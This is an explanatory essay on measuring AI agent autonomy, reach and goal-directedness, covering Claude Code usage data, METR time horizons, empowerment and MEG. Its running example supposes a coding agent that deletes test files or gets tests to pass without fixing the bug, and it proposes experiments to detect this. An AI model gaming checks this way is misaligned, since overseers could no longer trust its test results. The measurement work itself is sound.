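A *turn* lasts from the moment Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was growing fast.

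Turn length also depends on how fast the system runs. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute turn spent entirely generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, with the same amount of supervision.

Claude Code initiates many of its own stops. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine autonomy in use, and that testing before release cannot fully capture it.

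Autonomy also depends on who makes the decisions, which turn length does not show. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a classifier to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each prompt led to about ten actions, or about 16 in sessions where Claude did most of the planning. Prompts from experts led to 12 actions, compared with five for novices, so part of an agent's apparent independence comes from the user's skill. The study leaves out non-interactive sessions, where agents presumably run with the least supervision.

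### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what a model could do alone is the *time horizon*. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes an average of the successful times. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the curve can be written as

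P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of five hours and k = 1 (a made-up value), the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person an hour and a quarter, and on 20% of those that take 20 hours.

A five-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is for people. It does not mean that the agent can run unsupervised for five hours, a reading METR rejects in its FAQ. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At seven times human speed, a five-hour task takes about 43 minutes, and the agent still fails half the time. The human times are also for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than an employee who knows the code.

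A system can run unsupervised for a long time without having a long horizon. A thermostat runs for years without anyone watching, but each of its decisions would take a person a few seconds. Similarly, METR counts a list of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using comparisons with human task length to gauge goal complexity, which they score separately from autonomy.

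In its February study, Anthropic compares the two kinds of figure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could handle tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the numbers are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be true, given how short the median turn is, but the 42-minute figure is weak evidence for it, because an agent working at seven times human speed could finish a five-hour task in about that time.

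Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable. METR updated the measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

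The one-week figure applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

The rate of growth is better established than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of one 40-hour week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

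Equal multiples of human time are not equal increases in difficulty for AI systems either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

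*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The gap is a good reason not to apply METR's number to a company's daily work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Those tasks are self-contained and a program can score the results, while research inside a company is much messier.

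### Causal reach as control over what happens next

An agent can run for hours without changing anything that matters. One can measure its causal reach by treating its actions as messages and testing whether an observer who sees only what happens next can work out which action the agent took. The actions make a difference to what happens if the observer can always tell, but not if the observer can do no better than guess.

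*Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could send through this channel. The unit is the bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Wilson and colleagues define it as

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O), where

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)], summed over all actions a and observations o.

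Here p(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, p(o | a) is the probability of observing o afterwards, and p(o) is the overall probability of o. The quantity I(A; O) is the *mutual information* between action and observation, or how much one can learn about the action from the observation. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses its maximum over all possible distributions p(a), which is called the *channel capacity* in information theory.

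Suppose the factory robot can drop a part into any of four bins, and a camera shows which one. If the robot uses each bin a quarter of the time, p(o | a) is 1 when o is the bin it chose, and p(o) is 0.25 for each bin. The sum is 4 × 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits, and no other distribution over the bins gives more.

The thermostat has two actions. Say that the room is normally warmer ten minutes after the heating goes on and cooler ten minutes after it goes off, but that sunshine or a draught produces the wrong result 10% of the time. With both actions equally likely, each result has an overall probability of 0.5, and

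I = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits.

An error rate of 10% therefore removes almost half of the one bit that a perfectly reliable switch would have. Mutual information also depends on how often each action is chosen, and would be only 0.21 bits if the heating went on 90% of the time, so the definition takes the maximum over all action probabilities. If the boiler is broken, the temperature no longer depends on the action, so p(o | a) = p(o) in every case, each logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and empowerment is 0.

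The maximum may involve behaviour the agent would never show. Wilson and colleagues therefore call it *potential* empowerment, and contrast it with *actual* empowerment, which counts only the options the agent's goals and preferences leave open. Their example is a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but will shoot. Similarly, the thermostat always turns the heating on at 17 °C, so its actual empowerment at that temperature is zero. Potential empowerment matches causal reach better, because causal reach concerns what a system can change, whether or not it will.

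### The T-maze experiment

Wilson and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm, chosen at random, contains cheese, and the other gives a shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave, and it observes the same thing at every later step. The agent's goal is to reach the cheese, and it can plan only one step ahead.

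- **At the start, empowerment is 1 bit.** Going left and going right both lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so the agent cannot tell their results apart in advance. It has two distinguishable options, an arm or the cue, and log₂ 2 = 1.
- **Inside an arm, it is 0 bits.** Every action leads to the same observation.
- **After the cue, it is about 1.585 bits.** Each of the three actions now has its own predictable result, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585.

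The agent visits the cue first because its decision rule, which comes from a neuroscience theory called active inference, assigns value to reducing uncertainty. Visiting the cue increases the agent's empowerment, even though nobody made empowerment one of its goals.

Wilson and colleagues interpret the three values as low, intermediate and high agency. But a single agent gets all three, depending on where it is and what it knows, so the values describe its situation better than they describe what kind of agent it is. The cue also gives the agent no new power over the maze. An onlooker who already knew where the cheese was would calculate 1.585 bits even before the agent saw the cue, because each of the three actions would have a different, certain result. The extra 0.585 bits therefore come from the agent's knowledge. Knowledge can make an agent more effective, but an evaluator measuring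 what a system could physically change should not expect the result to rise when the system sees a cue.

The result also depends on what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze reports position, reward and context separately, which makes 24 possible combinations. Every action then leads to a different set of combinations, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and no longer differs between the stages. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about.

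The same problem would arise with the coding agent. If an observation is the full contents of the disk, thousands of possible edits each count as a different result. If an observation is only whether the tests pass, the agent can score at most one bit, however many files it can delete.

### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention empowerment as one way to measure impact, which they score from 0 to 1, with "comprehensive" impact starting at 0.67. Empowerment is measured in bits, so it would need to be converted to this scale. An obvious way to convert it, dividing by the maximum for the agent's number of actions, would give a reliable thermostat with two actions a score of 1 / log₂ 2 = 1, which counts as comprehensive impact.

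They take their own efficacy levels from this matrix:

| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, as a chatbot does when someone follows its advice. Unlike empowerment, the matrix takes into account how much the environment matters to human life, which is an advantage, but some of the results are odd. The thermostat's effects are local, temporary and physical, so it should get level 3, the same as a program with complete control over a simulated world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also gave level 3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

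The coding agent does not clearly fit any column of the matrix. A live payment database is neither a simulation nor a tangible object, and the agent can change it without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a heuristic that needs further analysis for each sector, and they suggest that it could also include speed, scale and reversibility.

### Control, harm and reversibility

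Empowerment depends on how well an observer can tell the results of a system's actions apart, not on how good or bad those results are, so it is a poor guide to harm. On an empty board, AlphaGo can place its first stone on any of 361 points, and each choice produces a visibly different position, which gives it log₂ 361 ≈ 8.5 bits of empowerment. A controller that can only open or close the floodgates of a dam has at most 1 bit, though it could do far more harm.

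*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, and separates the top two of its five levels by how easily an action can be undone. At level 1 a model only works with text that someone supplies, at level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources but not change them. Level 4 adds outside changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft that a caseworker can correct, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who authorised it, so a payment is no easier to recover when a manager has approved it.

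How hard it is to undo the coding agent's deletion of a test depends on how the programmer stores the files. If the repository keeps a version history, one command restores the test, but if the agent deleted the only copy, someone has to write it again. The agent's working folder looks the same in both cases, so empowerment calculated from that folder would be the same number of bits.

An evaluator could detect some irreversible actions by calculating empowerment again after the action. In the T-maze, for example, empowerment falls to 0 bits when the agent enters the trap. But this method only detects a loss of the agent's own options. An agent that emails a customer's private data to the wrong person harms the customer, but can do just as much afterwards as before.

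In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls, and the figure doesn't measure how serious they were.

### One model in three deployments

Anthropic also had Claude rate the tool calls for autonomy and risk on scales from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These ratings are one model's judgements, some of the actions may have been simulated, and risk is not quite the same as reach. Still, the ratings suggest that an agent's autonomy and the risk of its actions can vary separately.

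The same is true of a single model. Suppose a payments company deploys one language model in three ways:

| Deployment | What the model can do | Human involvement | Autonomy (Feng and colleagues) | Reach (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night watch | Read the company's code and public lists of security flaws, and report matches | None, apart from reading the reports | Level 5 | Level 3 |
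| Repair console | Change or delete anything in the live payment system | An engineer decides on each step, and no command runs without approval | Level 1 | Level 5 |
| Unattended repair | Change or delete anything in the live payment system | None, apart from an off-switch | Level 5 | Level 5 |

Unattended repair has the same autonomy as the night watch but more reach, and the same reach as the repair console but more autonomy. METR's time horizon for the model would be the same in all three cases, because METR tests models in scaffolds it chooses itself. If the model wrongly decided to delete a file on the night watch, nothing would happen, because it cannot delete anything there. At the repair console, the engineer could refuse the command, but in unattended repair the file would be gone before anyone knew.

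Safin and Balta argue that reach should shrink as autonomy grows, because people then have fewer chances to correct errors. By that reasoning, the company should be most reluctant to use unattended repair. But the repair console is safer only as long as the engineer reads the commands. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task poses similar risks to one that needs none. If the engineer approves every suggestion unread, the console works almost like unattended repair, even though its design and permissions haven't changed.

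## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

An agent's autonomy and reach do not determine what it tends to bring about. With the same permissions and lack of supervision, the unattended repair agent might spend a night restoring failed payments or changing records at random. Most formal measures of goal-directedness distinguish these cases using an idea from Dennett's intentional stance: a system is goal-directed to the extent that someone can predict its behaviour by assuming it has a certain goal. The repair agent's behaviour is directed towards restoring payments if assuming that goal helps an engineer predict its likely next command better than guessing would. Otherwise, it may still be directed towards a different goal. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictability amounts to having a goal, but an evaluator can measure it without settling the matter.

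### Agents and devices

To judge how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, we need another description to compare it with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a mechanical one. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* description names something the system optimises and derives the outputs from it. Every system can be described both ways. For a falling stone, the device description is better because Newton's laws directly predict its parabola, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola to be explained. The agent description is better for AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves. Although the network is purely reactive, its device description is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

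Orseau and colleagues compare the two kinds of description by Bayes' rule. Let M_g be the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, as a weighted average over possible goals, and let M_d be the same for the device descriptions. If both kinds start with a probability of one half, then

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The test case was a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for some mistakes. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and the contents of the cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The figures below are negative log likelihoods, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

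| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

On the straight path, the agent descriptions score 6.85 higher, so the path is e^6.85 ≈ 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis, and P(agent) is about 0.999. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as agent behavior, because a triangle is unlikely to reach such an awkward place by accident.

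The last row is less satisfactory because the formula has to divide all the probability between the two kinds of description, and neither predicts random movement well. It gives "device" 92%, but this does not mean that anyone has found a reactive rule behind the movement.

The result also depends on which agents the observer has considered. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, much worse than the device description's 64.49. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description scored 30.30, much better than the device description. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

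### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the baseline instead. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), gives a score for a particular goal. In its main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees whether a piece of cheese is on the left or the right (each is equally likely), and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

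The evaluator first chooses a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability p has an expected utility of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for this mouse, where p = 0.8. Expected utility can take any value from −1 to 1.

For each attainable value, the evaluator then works out the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest *entropy*. This keeps out assumptions that have nothing to do with the goal. For example, a mouse could also succeed 80% of the time by always finding the cheese on the right and finding it 60% of the time on the left. That policy includes a preference for the right-hand side, which wanting cheese does not explain. The most random policy with the same expected utility succeeds 80% of the time on each side. In a one-step problem like this, the most random policies all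 have the form

π(a | s) = exp(β · E[U | a, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | a′, s]), summed over all actions a′.

β measures how strongly the policy favours better outcomes. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action. For this mouse, β = ln 2, because that gives e^β = 2 and e^−β = 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

The third step is to find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does, judged by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual move. The best one is the policy with β = ln 2, which scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Someone who guesses at random gives each move a probability of one half and scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Subtracting the second from the first gives

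MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats.

A *nat* is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. In general,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( ln π′(D | s) − ln (1/n_D) ) ], summed over all decisions D.

Here π is the system's policy, π′ ranges over the most random policies for the utility function U, s is what the system knows when it makes decision D, and n_D is the number of options it has.

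MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. For the 80% mouse, one run provides little evidence. Over 20 independent runs, the expected evidence adds up to about 3.9 nats, or odds of roughly 47 to 1.

A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. Its expected utility is −0.6, and the most random policy with that value has β = −ln 2 and predicts its moves exactly as well as the corresponding policy predicts those of the cheese-seeking mouse. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and that avoiding cheese so regularly is no accident either. They mention that the score could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than random. Evaluators would be wise to do this, or at least to report the direction. Otherwise,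 a coding agent that reliably broke the tests would get the same score for "passing tests" as one that passed them just as reliably.

### Three proofs and a small cliff

MacDermott and colleagues proved three properties of the measure:

- **Rescaling the utility function does not change the score.** An evaluator can multiply all utilities by any number except zero, and add any constant. An older method of inferring goals from behaviour lacks this property. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, it gives a predictive score of −0.13 with the utilities above and −0.018 with the same utilities doubled, although the goal is the same. Since the multiplier can be negative, the property also implies the result for the mouse that avoids cheese.
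- **The score lies between zero and the sum of ln n_D over all decisions.** Choosing at random scores zero. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best one, or the only worst one.
- **A system scores zero for anything it cannot affect.** A thermostat wired to a broken boiler has no goal-directedness towards room temperature on this measure, however regularly it switches.

The second property makes it hard to compare systems. The mouse can score at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but AlphaGo could score up to ln 361 ≈ 5.9 nats on its first move alone. A larger total may only mean that a system had more options or made more decisions.

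If the evaluator has no particular goal in mind, they can compute MEG for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. For the mouse, there are only three cases, since it can like getting cheese, dislike it, or be indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues search with a neural network, which may miss the best-fitting utility function, so the result is a lower bound. They also prove that if an agent's actions affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. The search therefore need not always extend far into the future.

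They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them, and wind pushes the agent one square further up 30% of the time. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but made a varying share of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, it scored 2.4 for the real reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At 50% these scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and from 70% upwards both were close to zero. The tenfold gap at 10% is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in MEG's models, while an agent that errs at random is as likely to step off the cliff as to make a harmless detour.

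In the second experiment, the agent's policy was optimal, and MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the real reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it. The first column falls by about half, but it rises slightly at the last step, although the paper describes the decrease as steady. The second column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the official reward does. In the first row, the search result is lower than the score for the official reward, which suggests that the search missed a better candidate.

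MacDermott and colleagues ran these very small problems on a laptop, and they warn that the computation may be intractable for large systems. The computation also requires the evaluator to run various policies in the environment, so existing logs are not enough.

### Counting the goals that a policy would suit

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something easier to compute that does not require the evaluator to name a goal. They imagine drawing a policy in one of two ways. The first is to pick one at random from all possible policies, and the second is to invent a random reward function and pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

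G(π) = P(π | drawn through a reward function) / P(π | drawn at random).

A ratio above 1 means that the policy is more common among policies that are good at something than among policies in general. Nobody can check every reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from both sources. If the classifier gives a probability c that a policy was generated from a reward function, Bayes' rule gives G = c / (1 − c), so a c of 0.8 gives a G of 4.

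In 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was how often a policy chose an action that left the system in the same state. Policies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less often and reached more distinct states. A second version of the measure uses *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards for only a few states or transitions. This rules out contrived reward functions with a separate value for every step, which could make almost any policy look goal-directed.

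### Changing what the actions do

The measures so far score what a system actually does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. They use the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. MEG also gives the rock zero, but only because a rock has a single option and ln 1 = 0.

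Their example is another mouse, on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, which reverses the two probabilities of finding it. The mouse gets enough trials to learn this. If it switches to going left, its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve.

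A further test distinguishes ends from means. A mouse that wants cheese will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it heads for. But if the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

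Kenton and colleagues turned these tests into an algorithm and proved that it correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system under five assumptions, including that agents always maximise expected utility and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism in a way the agents know about. Real systems don't meet those conditions. MacDermott and colleagues regard the algorithm as theoretical. They add that its output depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms, so the same mouse is an agent in one diagram but not in another. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no verdict. But they concede that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations the evaluator has measured, whereas Kenton and colleagues' definition concerns what would happen in other situations.

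Adaptation can also be a matter of degree. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations.

The test suggests a more informative experiment than rerunning the coding agent's task with and without a failing test. The programmer could make the test suite count a missing file as a failure and tell the agent about the change. If the agent stops deleting test files, the deletions depended on their effect on the result. If it continues, they were probably a habit.

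### The thermostat under each test

| Test | Result for the thermostat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Roughly even between agent and device | "Heat when it is below 20 °C" and "keep the room near 20 °C" are about equally simple |
| MEG, for a room near 20 °C | 0.69 nats per decision, the maximum | It always takes the better of two actions |
| Xu and Rivera | About 1.2 in the simple model below | Its policy suits slightly more reward functions than an average policy does |
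| Kenton and colleagues, thermostat alone | Not an agent | If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch it on when the room was cold |
| Kenton and colleagues, thermostat with its designers | An agent | Designers who knew about the cooler would have built the thermostat differently |

The 1.2 comes from a model in which the room is either cold or warm. Heating makes it warm at the next step, and no heating makes it cold. There are four possible policies, so a random draw picks the thermostat's with probability 1/4. Each of the four possible transitions gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the best policy is the one with the highest long-run average reward. The thermostat alternates between cold and warm, so its policy is best if the average reward for these two changes is higher than both the reward for staying cold and the reward for staying warm. This happens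 with probability 7/24, so the ratio is (7/24) / (1/4) ≈ 1.17.

A broken thermostat that always heats gets a higher ratio, about 1.42, because staying warm forever is the best policy for more of these reward functions. Its MEG score depends on the goal. If the room is cold half the time, the broken thermostat scores zero for keeping the room near 20 °C and the maximum of 0.69 for making it as warm as possible. An engineer looking for faults would want to measure MEG for the intended goal, since Xu and Rivera's ratio doesn't account for which goal the policy serves.

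The last two rows give opposite answers because they concern different systems. Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The paper treats most trained game-playing systems and robots like the thermostat. The finished policy is fixed and generally fails the test, but the training process that produced it passes. Miehling and colleagues based their "functional agency" on this definition.

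### Trivial goals and missing variables

A common objection is that any behaviour fits some goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rock, which could be described as trying to convince all observers that it is a rock. Mathematically, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every behaviour, because no action is ever better than another.

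MEG gives the zero function a score of zero. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random of them is pure guessing, so the goal predicts behaviour no better than guessing does. The same reasoning applies to three cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025): a mouse in a grid with no cheese, a stone that craves cheese, and a mouse that "collects" a black hole, which swallows it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that if zero is the highest score available, all behaviours in the empty grid are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it matters little if the score measures evidence, because an experiment in which nothing the mouse does makes any difference cannot provide evidence about what it wants.

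A utility function over the system's own actions causes more trouble, because a coding agent that always runs the same commands then counts as maximally goal-directed towards running those commands. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and for the same reason expect little insight from scoring a language model on the text it outputs. They suggest defining the utility function only over results, leaving out the system's actions. The alternative is to give complicated goals less weight, as Orseau and colleagues do in the most general version of their method.

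Leaving variables out can also give a goal-directed agent a low score. If the evaluator records only whether the bug is fixed, an agent that reliably gets the tests to pass by other means could score close to zero, although its behaviour is highly predictable from the goal of passing the tests. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score is a lack of evidence for goal-directedness and does not show that the system has no goal.

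Even with the right variables, the goal can be described more or less finely. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could replace the cheese with bread, and then with a different cheese, but each experiment leaves finer distinctions open. Most evaluations don't need to settle them all. A software company needs to know whether its agent aims to fix bugs or to pass tests, because the two goals lead to different behaviour when the tests can be passed without fixing the bug, and it can test that case directly.

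Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that choose at the same time, where the best move for each depends on what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can model such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Treating the second mouse as a fixed part of the environment would be simpler, but the score would then hold only for that partner. This is a serious limitation for agents that work with people and with one another.

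### Small differences between policies

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose two robots follow the same rules everywhere in a building except at the entrance, where one turns left and the other right. Under these rules, a robot in the left wing takes the unique shortest route to a charger, and a robot in the right wing wanders at random. Over 100 moves with four possible directions each, the robot that turns left could score up to 100 × ln 4 ≈ 139 nats, and the robot that turns right would score almost nothing.

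Each number correctly describes what that robot did, but it doesn't describe the robot's rules in general. An evaluator can correct for this by starting each robot in each wing. More broadly, MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG after deliberately changing the environment. Such changes could also reveal goals that predicted behaviour only because they happened to coincide with the real one.

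### Dependence on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency itself, not just a particular score, depends on the observer's choices. In their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs. The observer has to make a choice to apply each of these four conditions, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

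For a language-model agent, where the boundary is drawn determines whether OpenClaw's half-hourly prompt is part of the agent or a message from outside. Whether a system adapts similarly depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat adapts if any change in output counts, since it responds to the temperature, but not if its rule has to change, since it always responds to the same temperature in the same way. As for the source of action, Kenton and colleagues themselves say that the result of their test depends on which variables are in the model.

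Once the frame is fixed, the scores are not arbitrary. Two evaluators who use the same variables, utility function and situations will both get 0.19 for the mouse. Physicists can measure speed even though it also depends on a frame of reference, but they have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another. No comparable rules exist for agency. Abel and colleagues say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof of their thesis. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention preferring frames that predict or explain more as one option.

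Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure", because the result describes the fit between a system and a model of it. MacDermott and colleagues already say something close to this when they call MEG the evidence that a set of variables provides. The two papers also differ little in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard would keep the measures but want researchers to state the assumptions prominently, and they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents.

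Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways. They direct the argument partly at Xu and Rivera, who tested their own classifier on the inner workings of a language model. But that classifier only had to detect how sparse the training signal was, so the result counts less against their work than against attempts to identify which goal a network has.

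### What behaviour leaves open

Even perfect prediction in familiar situations can leave the goal uncertain. A mouse that walks away from cheese may dislike cheese, or it may want the cheese and be wrong about where it is. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, and that recovering both from behaviour requires further assumptions.

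Knowing the goal does not remove the problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, in order to make as many patients as possible do well. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in the patients it has seen, including how the results go together with blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything the AI has observed:

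| Share of patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has watched the AI choose treatment 1 cannot tell which model it uses, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients. Across all models that fit the data, its estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8.

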